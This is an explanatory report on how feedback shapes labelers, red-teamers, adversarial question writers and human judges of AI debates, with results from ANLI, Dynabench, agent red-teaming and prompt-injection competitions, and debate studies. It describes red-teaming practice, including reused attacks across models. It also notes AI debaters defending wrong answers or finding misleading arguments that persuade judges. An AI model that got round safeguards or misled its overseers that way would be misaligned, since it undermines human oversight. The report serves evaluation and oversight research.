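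Relabeling everything makes sense when a correction changes the meaning of the main category, or when the dataset is small enough. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends testing and revising the guidelines in small rounds first, then using the final version for the whole dataset. This takes less work than correcting thousands of labels later, but raters may still encounter unanticipated cases during an eight-week campaign.

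Sometimes the guidelines are fine and one rater has misread them. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes a campaign to label comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, in which about 2% of the items were gold. The organisers paused any rater whose agreement fell too low, retrained them on the relevant kind of case, and required them to qualify again before continuing. They also reviewed the affected batches and relabeled them where necessary. With so few gold items, a misreading could still affect hundreds of labels before anyone noticed.

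Organisers should save the old labels when raters relabel items. The software in Lequeu and colleagues' study let raters go back and change their earlier labels. If a system keeps only the latest label, an item from the first week may reflect a standard the raters agreed on a month later, and comparisons of labels from before and after a meeting become unreliable.

A short reason for each change is also worth recording. In *Beyond the Keyword*, the reviewers settled 489 disagreements without noting why, so nobody can now tell which came from raters' mistakes and which from gaps in the guidelines.

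Labels that are meant to record people's own opinions are an exception. If a rater finds an answer rude and later learns that the company doesn't, asking the rater again will mostly measure the effect of telling them. The company should keep the first label and get further opinions from people who haven't seen the company's view.

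## Red-teamers and writers of adversarial questions

**Red-teamers** try to make a model fail, and writers of adversarial questions try to write questions that are too hard for it. Both groups write their own items, whereas labelers judge items that the organisers send them. Feedback to red-teamers and question writers therefore changes what they look for and what the organisers find out. Suppose the company asks ten of its raters to provoke harmful answers from its chatbot and pays a bonus for each one. If the early bonuses all go to questions about drugs, the company will soon have many drug questions and know little about the chatbot's other faults.

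A red-teamer can learn up to three things about an attempt:

- **The model's response** is whatever the chatbot wrote. Red-teamers usually see it at once, and they need it to decide what to try next.
- **The automatic verdict** comes from software that decides whether the attempt succeeded. The software may compare the model's answer with the writer's own answer key, or ask another language model to judge the response.
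- **The human check** comes later, when someone decides whether the failure was real.

The automatic verdict and the human check can disagree. If a question writer's answer key is wrong, the software will record a failure when the model gives the right answer. A grader might also mark an answer about poisonous plants as harmful when it only tells parents which ones to keep out of the garden.

### Expert feedback without a model

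In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested feedback on writers who saw no model. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group just wrote questions. Another also explained the reasoning behind each question and what made it hard. The other two groups went through training and several rounds of feedback.

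The training began with two quizzes on what makes a question clear, difficult and creative and its wrong answers tempting. People received immediate feedback on the first quiz but none on the second, so that the second could serve as a test. They then wrote practice questions, and the best 60% of writers went on to three small rounds of writing. After each round, they received feedback, and the best 80% earned a bonus and continued. Experts graded all three rounds for one group. For the other, experts graded only the first round, and the best writers graded the remaining two.

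Nangia and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with that of two language models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. The table shows how far the models trailed people on questions where everyone who checked the answer agreed.

| Protocol | Cost per question, without experts' time | RoBERTa's gap (points) | UnifiedQA's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Writing with explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
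| Training, with later feedback from other writers | $5.00 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Training, with feedback from experts | $3.76 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled both gaps. It also seems to have removed some clues that gave away the answer. A model that saw the passage and the answer options, but not the question, was right on 52% of the items written with expert feedback, compared with 70% of those from the group that only wrote questions.

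Feedback from other writers worked less well, probably because their grades were unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between graders, was 0.33 for the writers and 0.65 for the experts. In the peer-feedback group, questions became harder mainly between the first round, the only one experts graded, and the second.

Asking for explanations did not help on its own. In a sample of 100 explanations, 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of those were trivial. Nobody rewarded good explanations or removed people who wrote poor ones, so the result is weak evidence about projects that audit explanations.

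The trial can't separate the effect of learning from that of selection, since only a fifth of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final round. The trained writers also produced more disputed questions. All the checkers agreed on 58% of the questions from the expert-feedback group, compared with 71% from the group that only wrote. If the disputed questions are included, UnifiedQA's gap is about the same for both groups (3.0 and 3.3 points). Nangia and colleagues had good reason to exclude questions that may have no clear answer, but a company would still have to pay for them.

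Grading took experts about 30 minutes per writer, so one round for 50 people would take 25 hours. After training, each new question cost $1.75, the same as in the untrained group. The training is therefore more worthwhile in a long campaign than in a short one.

### Writing against a live model

Writers get feedback much faster when they see a model's response, but that feedback comes from one particular model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave writers a passage and asked for a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Writers immediately saw the probabilities the model gave to the three labels. If the model chose the right label, they tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. At least two other people then had to confirm each apparent error, and writers earned a bonus only for confirmed errors.

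| Round | Apparent model errors | Confirmed model errors | Share of apparent errors confirmed | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 6.4 |

Nie and colleagues used stronger models after the first round, and confirmed model errors fell by more than half. Apparent errors that people could not confirm fell only from about 11% to 9% of examples. Without a human check, about half of the writers' apparent successes in the later rounds would have been misleading.

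In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this method into a public platform and reported confirmed error rates of 33% to 44% on four language tasks. Nearly all the examples for one task came from *Adversarial NLI*, yet the task's error rate was 33%, while Nie and colleagues had reported 9.5% overall. The two projects must have counted attempts differently, so organisers shouldn't compare such rates without checking which attempts the denominator includes.

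Kiela and colleagues worried that writers would focus on one weakness of one model. They suggested having writers face several models with different designs, and testing new models on the examples from every earlier round. They also found that people wrote more varied sentences when they edited a real product or service review than when they started from scratch.

The worry about narrow data was justified. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), 741 people wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Some wrote without a model, and others earned a bonus for each question that a model got wrong. Fooling the model with all five questions about a passage doubled their pay. The table compares the questions written without a model with those written against BERT, one of the two models used.

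| First word | Written without a model | Written to fool the model | Did fool the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| Who | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| When | 13% | 9% | 4% |

Writers asked less about dates and names, probably because the model was good at them. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model narrowed the range of questions further. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on those questions, it did significantly worse on 9 of 12 outside datasets than when they trained it on questions written without a model. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better only on other adversarial tests. A random sample of all the writers' attempts generally made better training data than the successful ones alone, so the failed attempts are worth keeping.

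A changing target can counteract this narrowing. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds with three separate groups of writers. One group wrote without a model, another faced the same model throughout, and the third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

| | No model | Same model | Retrained model |
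|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs in the examples | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity of each example to its closest match (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy of a newer model trained on the examples | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

Writers could keep fooling the unchanged model at about the same rate, so they had little reason to look for new ways to do it. Those facing the retrained model succeeded less and less often, and their examples were the most varied.

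After four rounds, the data written without a model still produced the most accurate models. After 20 rounds, models trained on the retrained group's data made 26% fewer errors than those trained on data written without a model, although each adversarial example cost about twice as much. These results all concerned the same ten passages, and on outside datasets the three kinds of data worked about equally well.

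These studies used models that are long out of date. Later projects have recruited specialists and offered bigger prizes. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, a question had to defeat several leading models before a person would look at it. One participant, cesaregardito, writes in *Humanity's last exam* that the website tried each question on three basic models and, if all three failed, on two advanced ones. According to Scale AI, writers tried more than 70,000 questions, of which 13,000 went to expert review, and the organisers initially chose 3,000.

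### How false successes multiply

Even a fairly accurate automatic grader can add many false successes to a collection. Suppose the company's red-teamers make 1,000 attempts, and 10% of them produce a harmful answer. The grader correctly marks all 100 of these as successes, but also marks 5% of the other 900 as successes. It reports 145 successes, of which 45, or 31%, are false.

In general, if a share r of attempts really succeeds and the grader wrongly passes a share e of the rest, the share of reported successes that are false is

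e(1 − r) / [r + e(1 − r)]

As the chatbot gets safer, r falls and the share of reported successes that are false rises. If only 1% of attempts really succeed, that share is 83%, even though the grader is as accurate as before. The same arithmetic would explain why people confirmed a smaller share of the apparent errors after Nie and colleagues brought in stronger models.

Now suppose red-teamers get instant verdicts and, from round two, spend half their attempts on new ideas and half on variations of whatever scored in the previous round. Variations on a false success score again 80% of the time, because the grader tends to repeat its mistakes on similar text. Variations on a real success work only 40% of the time, because the chatbot's answers vary and the developers are fixing known faults.

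| Round | Reported successes | Real | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 2 | 335 | 188 | 147 | 44% |
| 3 | 360 | 162 | 198 | 55% |
| 4 | 382 | 140 | 242 | 63% |
| 5 | 399 | 123 | 276 | 69% |

The red-teamers seem to improve every round, but from round three onwards they find fewer real failures. This can happen without any cheating if they just repeat what worked.

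If people checked every success before the next round and told the red-teamers which were real, rounds two to five would each produce 250 real successes and about 23 false ones. The share of false successes would stay at about 8%.

The check doesn't prevent repetition, though. With or without it, only 300 of the real successes over the five rounds come from new ideas, compared with 500 if the red-teamers had never repeated themselves.

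The result depends on the 80% and 40%, which are assumptions. If both kinds of success were equally easy to repeat, the false share would stay at 31%. The company could find out which case applies by having people check 50 randomly chosen successes in each round, which would measure a false share of 69% with a standard error of about 7 points.

Waiting for human checks also has drawbacks. As in labeling, misunderstandings last longer when feedback is late. Some red-teamers may also lose interest if they don't know whether they are succeeding, especially when success takes many tries. None of the studies of question writing compared instant with delayed verdicts, so the size of these effects is unknown.

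### How recent competitions reveal results

Competitions in 2025 and 2026 handled this trade-off differently. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI developers sponsored the largest, which ran for a month in spring 2025 on a platform belonging to the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times.

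*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that a later competition on the same platform had 464 participants, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes after the removal of duplicates. OpenAI held its own challenge in August 2025, with $500,000 in prizes. It wanted only flaws that nobody had identified before (Weedon, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, 2025). MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 entrants. Gray Swan offered only four prizes of $250 at the DEF CON security conference.

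| Competition | When participants learned their results | Reward for novelty | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Model results at once, prizes before the paper appeared | Prizes for the 550 best questions | Two rounds of expert review |
| UK AISI challenge | Automatic verdict at once, appeals later | One scored success per person, model and target behaviour, plus bounties for being first | On appeal |
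| OpenAI challenge | After entries closed | Novelty was a judging criterion | Expert panel |
| DEF CON contest | After the contest closed | Prizes for the most interesting entries | Panel of judges |

The appeals in the UK AISI challenge were a sensible addition to instant verdicts. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants could ask for a human review, and a successful appeal kept its original submission time, so nobody lost a race by waiting. But appeals correct only successes wrongly marked as failures, because participants have no reason to appeal a success they didn't deserve. The organisers later applied a stricter automatic judge when they selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark.

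If a grader had judged all 1.8 million attempts and wrongly passed 5% of the failures, it would have produced nearly 90,000 false successes. That is more than all the successes reported, so the real error rate per attempt must have been lower. Competitions can reduce the number of verdicts by letting people try several times before submitting, as the later one did, but a 5% error rate on that competition's submissions would still make about 36% of its successes false.

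Counting each person's success only once per model and behaviour removes the reward for repeating it exactly, but people can still reuse one idea on other models and behaviours. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least five behaviours and two models. In the results Gray Swan published in 2025, the top five participants tied on 924 successes out of a possible 968 combinations, and speed broke the tie. At that point, the leaderboard was rewarding quick coverage more than new discoveries.

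OpenAI's approach gave entrants no grader to exploit. Its judges scored severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But entrants couldn't use the judges' opinions to improve their work during the contest. This probably matters less to experienced researchers than to the newcomers Gray Swan hoped to attract when it relaunched its platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

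The company has only ten red-teamers, so it could compromise by showing them the chatbot's responses at once and having people check the apparent successes every day or two. Bonuses would depend on the human check and would be smaller for variations on attacks already known to work. In the worked example, such a variation is four times as likely to work as a new idea, so it should earn less than a quarter of the bonus. Otherwise, repeating old successes would pay at least as well as looking for new ones.

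Red-teamers also get better with practice, which complicates comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 was added to the UK AISI challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Like drift among raters, practice could distort the company's comparison of two chatbot versions, but it would make the newer one look less safe. The company should have its red-teamers attack both versions in the same week, in random order and without knowing which is which.

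## Human judges of debates

When a red-teamer reports a harmful answer, someone at the company can usually check it by reading it. This gets harder as the chatbot's answers become more specialised. A rater who never studied chemistry can't tell a working poison recipe from a useless one, and the company may not have enough chemists to check them all. For such cases, AI safety researchers have proposed **debate**, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. If each debater exposes the other's false claims, lying should become a losing strategy.

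To test debate, researchers need questions that have known answers but that judges can't answer alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two debaters had read the story, and one defended the right answer while the other defended a wrong one. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The average debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

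For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of being told to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues call this **consultancy**.

Nineteen people, most of them from a university debating team, took turns as judges and debaters between February and August 2023. In some of the 413 sessions, the language model GPT-4 generated the arguments.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Calibration error |
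|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

The 10-point advantage of human debate over a human adviser was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debate had no advantage with GPT-4.

Everyone saw the correct answer as soon as a session ended. The judge then filled in a form, explaining among other things why they had been right or wrong. Later in the project, the whole group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

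Michael and colleagues gave this feedback so that judges could adjust their strategy after mistakes and become as effective as possible. They were interested in how well debate works among skilled people, and they could collect only limited data. They therefore wanted to get close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. They warn that such feedback may not be available when people use debate in practice. For example, a company using debate to find out which poison recipes work wouldn't already know the answers.

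### What overconfidence cost the judges

The calibration error in the table is based on final judgments, grouped into 10-point bands of stated confidence. It is the average gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each band, weighted by the number of judgments in the band. An error of 0.11 therefore means an average gap of 11 percentage points. Part of this is noise, since 154 perfectly calibrated judgments spread evenly from 50% to 100% would produce an error of about 0.06 by chance alone.

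In human debates, the judges were underconfident when they reported less than 90% confidence and overconfident when they reported more. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time, so they made more than twice as many mistakes as their confidence implied.

The scoring system gave them a reason to avoid this. A judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Scores closer to zero are better, and a judge who immediately says 50% gets −1. This is a **proper** score, which means that judges get the best average by stating what they really believe.

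Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time. The table leaves out the penalty for continuing.

| Stated confidence | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −0.18 | −3.06 | −0.53 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.58 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −0.81 |

Most of the loss comes from going above 95%. Saying 95% instead of 88% costs 0.05 points per debate, while saying 99% costs 0.28.

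The real judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, or about −0.8 without the penalty. A judge who was right 84% of the time and said "84%" in every debate would have averaged −0.63, so the group would have scored better by always stating that confidence. Their stated confidence may still have been informative, because the logarithm penalizes extreme mistakes so heavily that a few can outweigh many good judgments.

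### Why feedback may not have fixed it

The study's appendices check whether the results depend on the choice of story, question or judge, but not whether judges improved with practice, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

Judges may have had too little feedback. The 154 human debates average about eight per participant. Someone who is right 88% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in eight debates, and so never learning that 99% confidence is too high. The two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, so they never got feedback on human debates that they were wrong. The other judges were right about 80% of the time.

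Feedback on single outcomes can also encourage overconfidence. In seven debates out of eight, the judge in the example learns that they were right and gets a better score for saying 99% than for saying 88%. The eighth debate more than cancels these gains, but it may feel like bad luck. Before judges submitted, the software showed them what they would score if they were right or wrong. They could also see their average score on a leaderboard, but this combined accuracy, confidence and the penalty for continuing. Michael and colleagues don't describe giving judges a summary of their calibration, the type of feedback that worked in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's laboratory training.

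One judge could not have provided enough data for such a summary. At 88% accuracy, a judge's success rate over eight debates has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The organisers could have pooled the judges' results and told everyone that judges were wrong in 12% of the debates where they were at least 95% sure.

The leaderboard may have contributed to judges' overconfidence. A proper score rewards honesty in people who want the best average, but not necessarily in people who want to come first. If judges are right 88% of the time, one who always says 99% has a 36% chance of averaging −0.01 over eight debates, while one who always says 88% can never do better than −0.18. Among many judges, the winner is likely to be overconfident and lucky. Michael and colleagues asked participants to maximise their average and paid them by the hour regardless of score, so it's unclear how much they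 cared about the ranking.

The debaters also changed, as people joined and left the project and GPT-4 started debating in July. A judge who had learned how much to trust one debater might have had to start again with the next.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from mistakes in the answer key. After each session, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it no better than the alternative 10% of the time, and wrong or probably wrong another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that the best possible accuracy was about 92.5%. A judge who understood the story perfectly but couldn't spot the faulty questions would still have been overconfident if they always said 99%.

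Repeated feedback also failed to stop judges from ending debates too early. In a third of the wrong decisions in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond. Continuing was usually worthwhile. For a judge who is 90% confident, one more round is worthwhile if it raises confidence by just two percentage points. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges also weighed their own time and effort. They suggest requiring at least one more round in these situations, which would work even when nobody knows the right answers.

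### What the judges may have learned

Over several months, judges could have become better at recognising true claims, recognising the habits of particular debaters, or predicting the answer key. Any of these would raise their accuracy in the experiment, but only better recognition of true claims would help with questions nobody can answer yet.

Some advice from the group meetings seems useful anywhere. Judges learned to ask for more evidence, to have debaters extend their quotes, and to confront a single adviser with the case for the other answer. Checking claims also matters for AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped only when two conditions held: the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them, and the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

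Other advice applied only to GPT-4. The group recommended asking it to summarise the whole story, because it sometimes revealed the right answer while defending the wrong one. They also learned to treat a lack of quotes as a sign that it was defending the wrong answer. These tactics may help explain why judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. A newer model might not have GPT-4's weaknesses, and a judge who still relied on them could trust a wrong answer because it came with plenty of quotes.

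Judges may have learned to read the human debaters in the same way. Participants could see who else was in a session only after they had filled in the form. In a group of 19, a judge could gradually match writing styles to names and remember who was good at defending wrong answers.

The judges also had good reason to study the revealed answers. Their instructions were to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and the organisers explained how the questions had been written. The judges therefore learned something about the writers' habits from each revealed answer, much as labelers learn what an expert panel wants by seeing its consensus. In real use, there may be no question writer whose habits judges can learn. Michael and colleagues point out that the meaning of an ambiguous question then depends on who is asking and why.

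### Accuracy after the feedback stops

The 84% figure may therefore be too optimistic for judges who never see the correct answers. For example, if judges started at 74% and improved steadily to 94% over the campaign, their average would be 84%, but a company that hired new judges and gave them no feedback should expect 74%.

A company that trains its judges on questions with known answers might do better than 84% if everything they learned carries over to new questions and new debaters. But if half of the 20-point improvement came from knowing the debaters and the answer key, accuracy on new questions with new debaters would be 84%, which would match the published average only by coincidence. Readers can't tell from that average which of these would happen.

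Judges without feedback may also become less accurate over time. AI debaters trained to win might discover misleading arguments that persuade judges. Judges who never see the correct answers may keep rewarding these arguments because they have less chance to notice that a certain kind keeps fooling them.

Feedback also complicates the comparison between debate and consultancy. The consultancy sessions began in June, after participants had been debating for months, so they had less practice with single advisers. This could explain part of the 10-point gap. But they also brought more general experience to the consultancy sessions, which would shrink the gap. Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between judges, and the advantage of human debate remained barely significant (p = 0.049). Adding each judge's session number to the same analysis would be an easy first check for learning.

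### Two studies with less feedback

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of stories but had language models do all the arguing. They hired 30 judges and showed them the correct answers only during the first week, on 24 easy questions about magazine articles. The judges never saw the answers to the harder questions about stories that made up the rest of the project. The researchers withheld these answers to reduce learning effects and to find out whether training on easy questions with known answers prepares people for hard questions without known answers.

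They also selected judges without using the hard answers. After a second week, they kept 21 people based on how often each person agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their decisions. Ranking the judges by accuracy afterwards gave very similar results. The company could select judges this way without using up any gold items, although agreement is a poor guide when most judges make the same mistake.

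In the four-week final test, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. During the preceding weeks, also without feedback, their accuracy in ordinary debates ranged from 86% to 92% across batches. This is mildly reassuring for long campaigns, but the researchers kept changing the debaters and questions, which could have hidden a gradual decline in the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues also found that combining up to six judges' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. The company could try this with its five raters per answer without telling them the correct answers.

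Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, but this may not have been an effect of feedback. The software didn't let them report confidence above 95%, and they had spent an hour or two on an online calibration game. Such training can lower people's confidence generally, as it did with Kelly and Mandel's intelligence analysts.

The game replaced a quadratic score, similar to the Brier score, that Khan and colleagues had shown during the first two weeks. Many judges thought the best way to maximise that score was to be as confident as possible every time. Its small penalty for overconfidence may have contributed to this mistake. For the judge who is right 88% of the time, saying 99% instead of 88% increases the average squared error only from 0.106 to 0.118, but makes the average logarithmic score about 50% worse.

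In a more recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 507 people across five conditions. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so they couldn't learn from one to the next. The published procedure doesn't mention showing anyone the correct answer, and seeing it at the end couldn't have affected a later judgment.

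The questions concerned scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. In the main debate condition, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41% to 58%. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people who talked to a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. They received no feedback, so they had no way to learn that their accuracy hadn't improved.

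| Study | When judges saw correct answers | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | After every session | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | During the first week only, on easy questions | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | No reveal described, one session each | 58% | 49% |

Debate has an advantage of 9 or 10 points in every row. This weakly suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on feedback, even if overall accuracy does. But the similarity may be a coincidence. The difference in the last row has a standard error of almost 8 points, and debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

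The differences in overall accuracy between the studies are even weaker evidence about the effect of feedback. Khan and colleagues' judges had less feedback than Michael and colleagues' judges and were slightly more accurate, but they faced different debaters and answered questions from a set with more of the ambiguous cases removed. Carro and colleagues' participants were beginners who read a few short arguments, without verified quotes from a source text.

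### The missing comparison

None of these experiments randomly assigned judges to different feedback schedules. A direct test would give every group the same kinds of questions and debaters. One group would see the correct answer after every debate, another only during a training week, and a third never. A fourth could receive summaries of the group's calibration instead of individual answers.

All the groups would then judge a final set of debates without feedback. Some should involve familiar debaters and others new ones, to show how much the judges had learned about particular debaters. Some questions should also come from new writers, with answers that experts have checked independently. If the group with constant feedback did better only with familiar debaters and writers, its advantage would have little practical use.

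Detecting a difference between 84% and 78% accuracy would take about 670 independent judgments per group. In practice it would take more, because judgments by the same person or on the same question tend to be similar. That would be expensive but not unrealistic, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments over their whole project.
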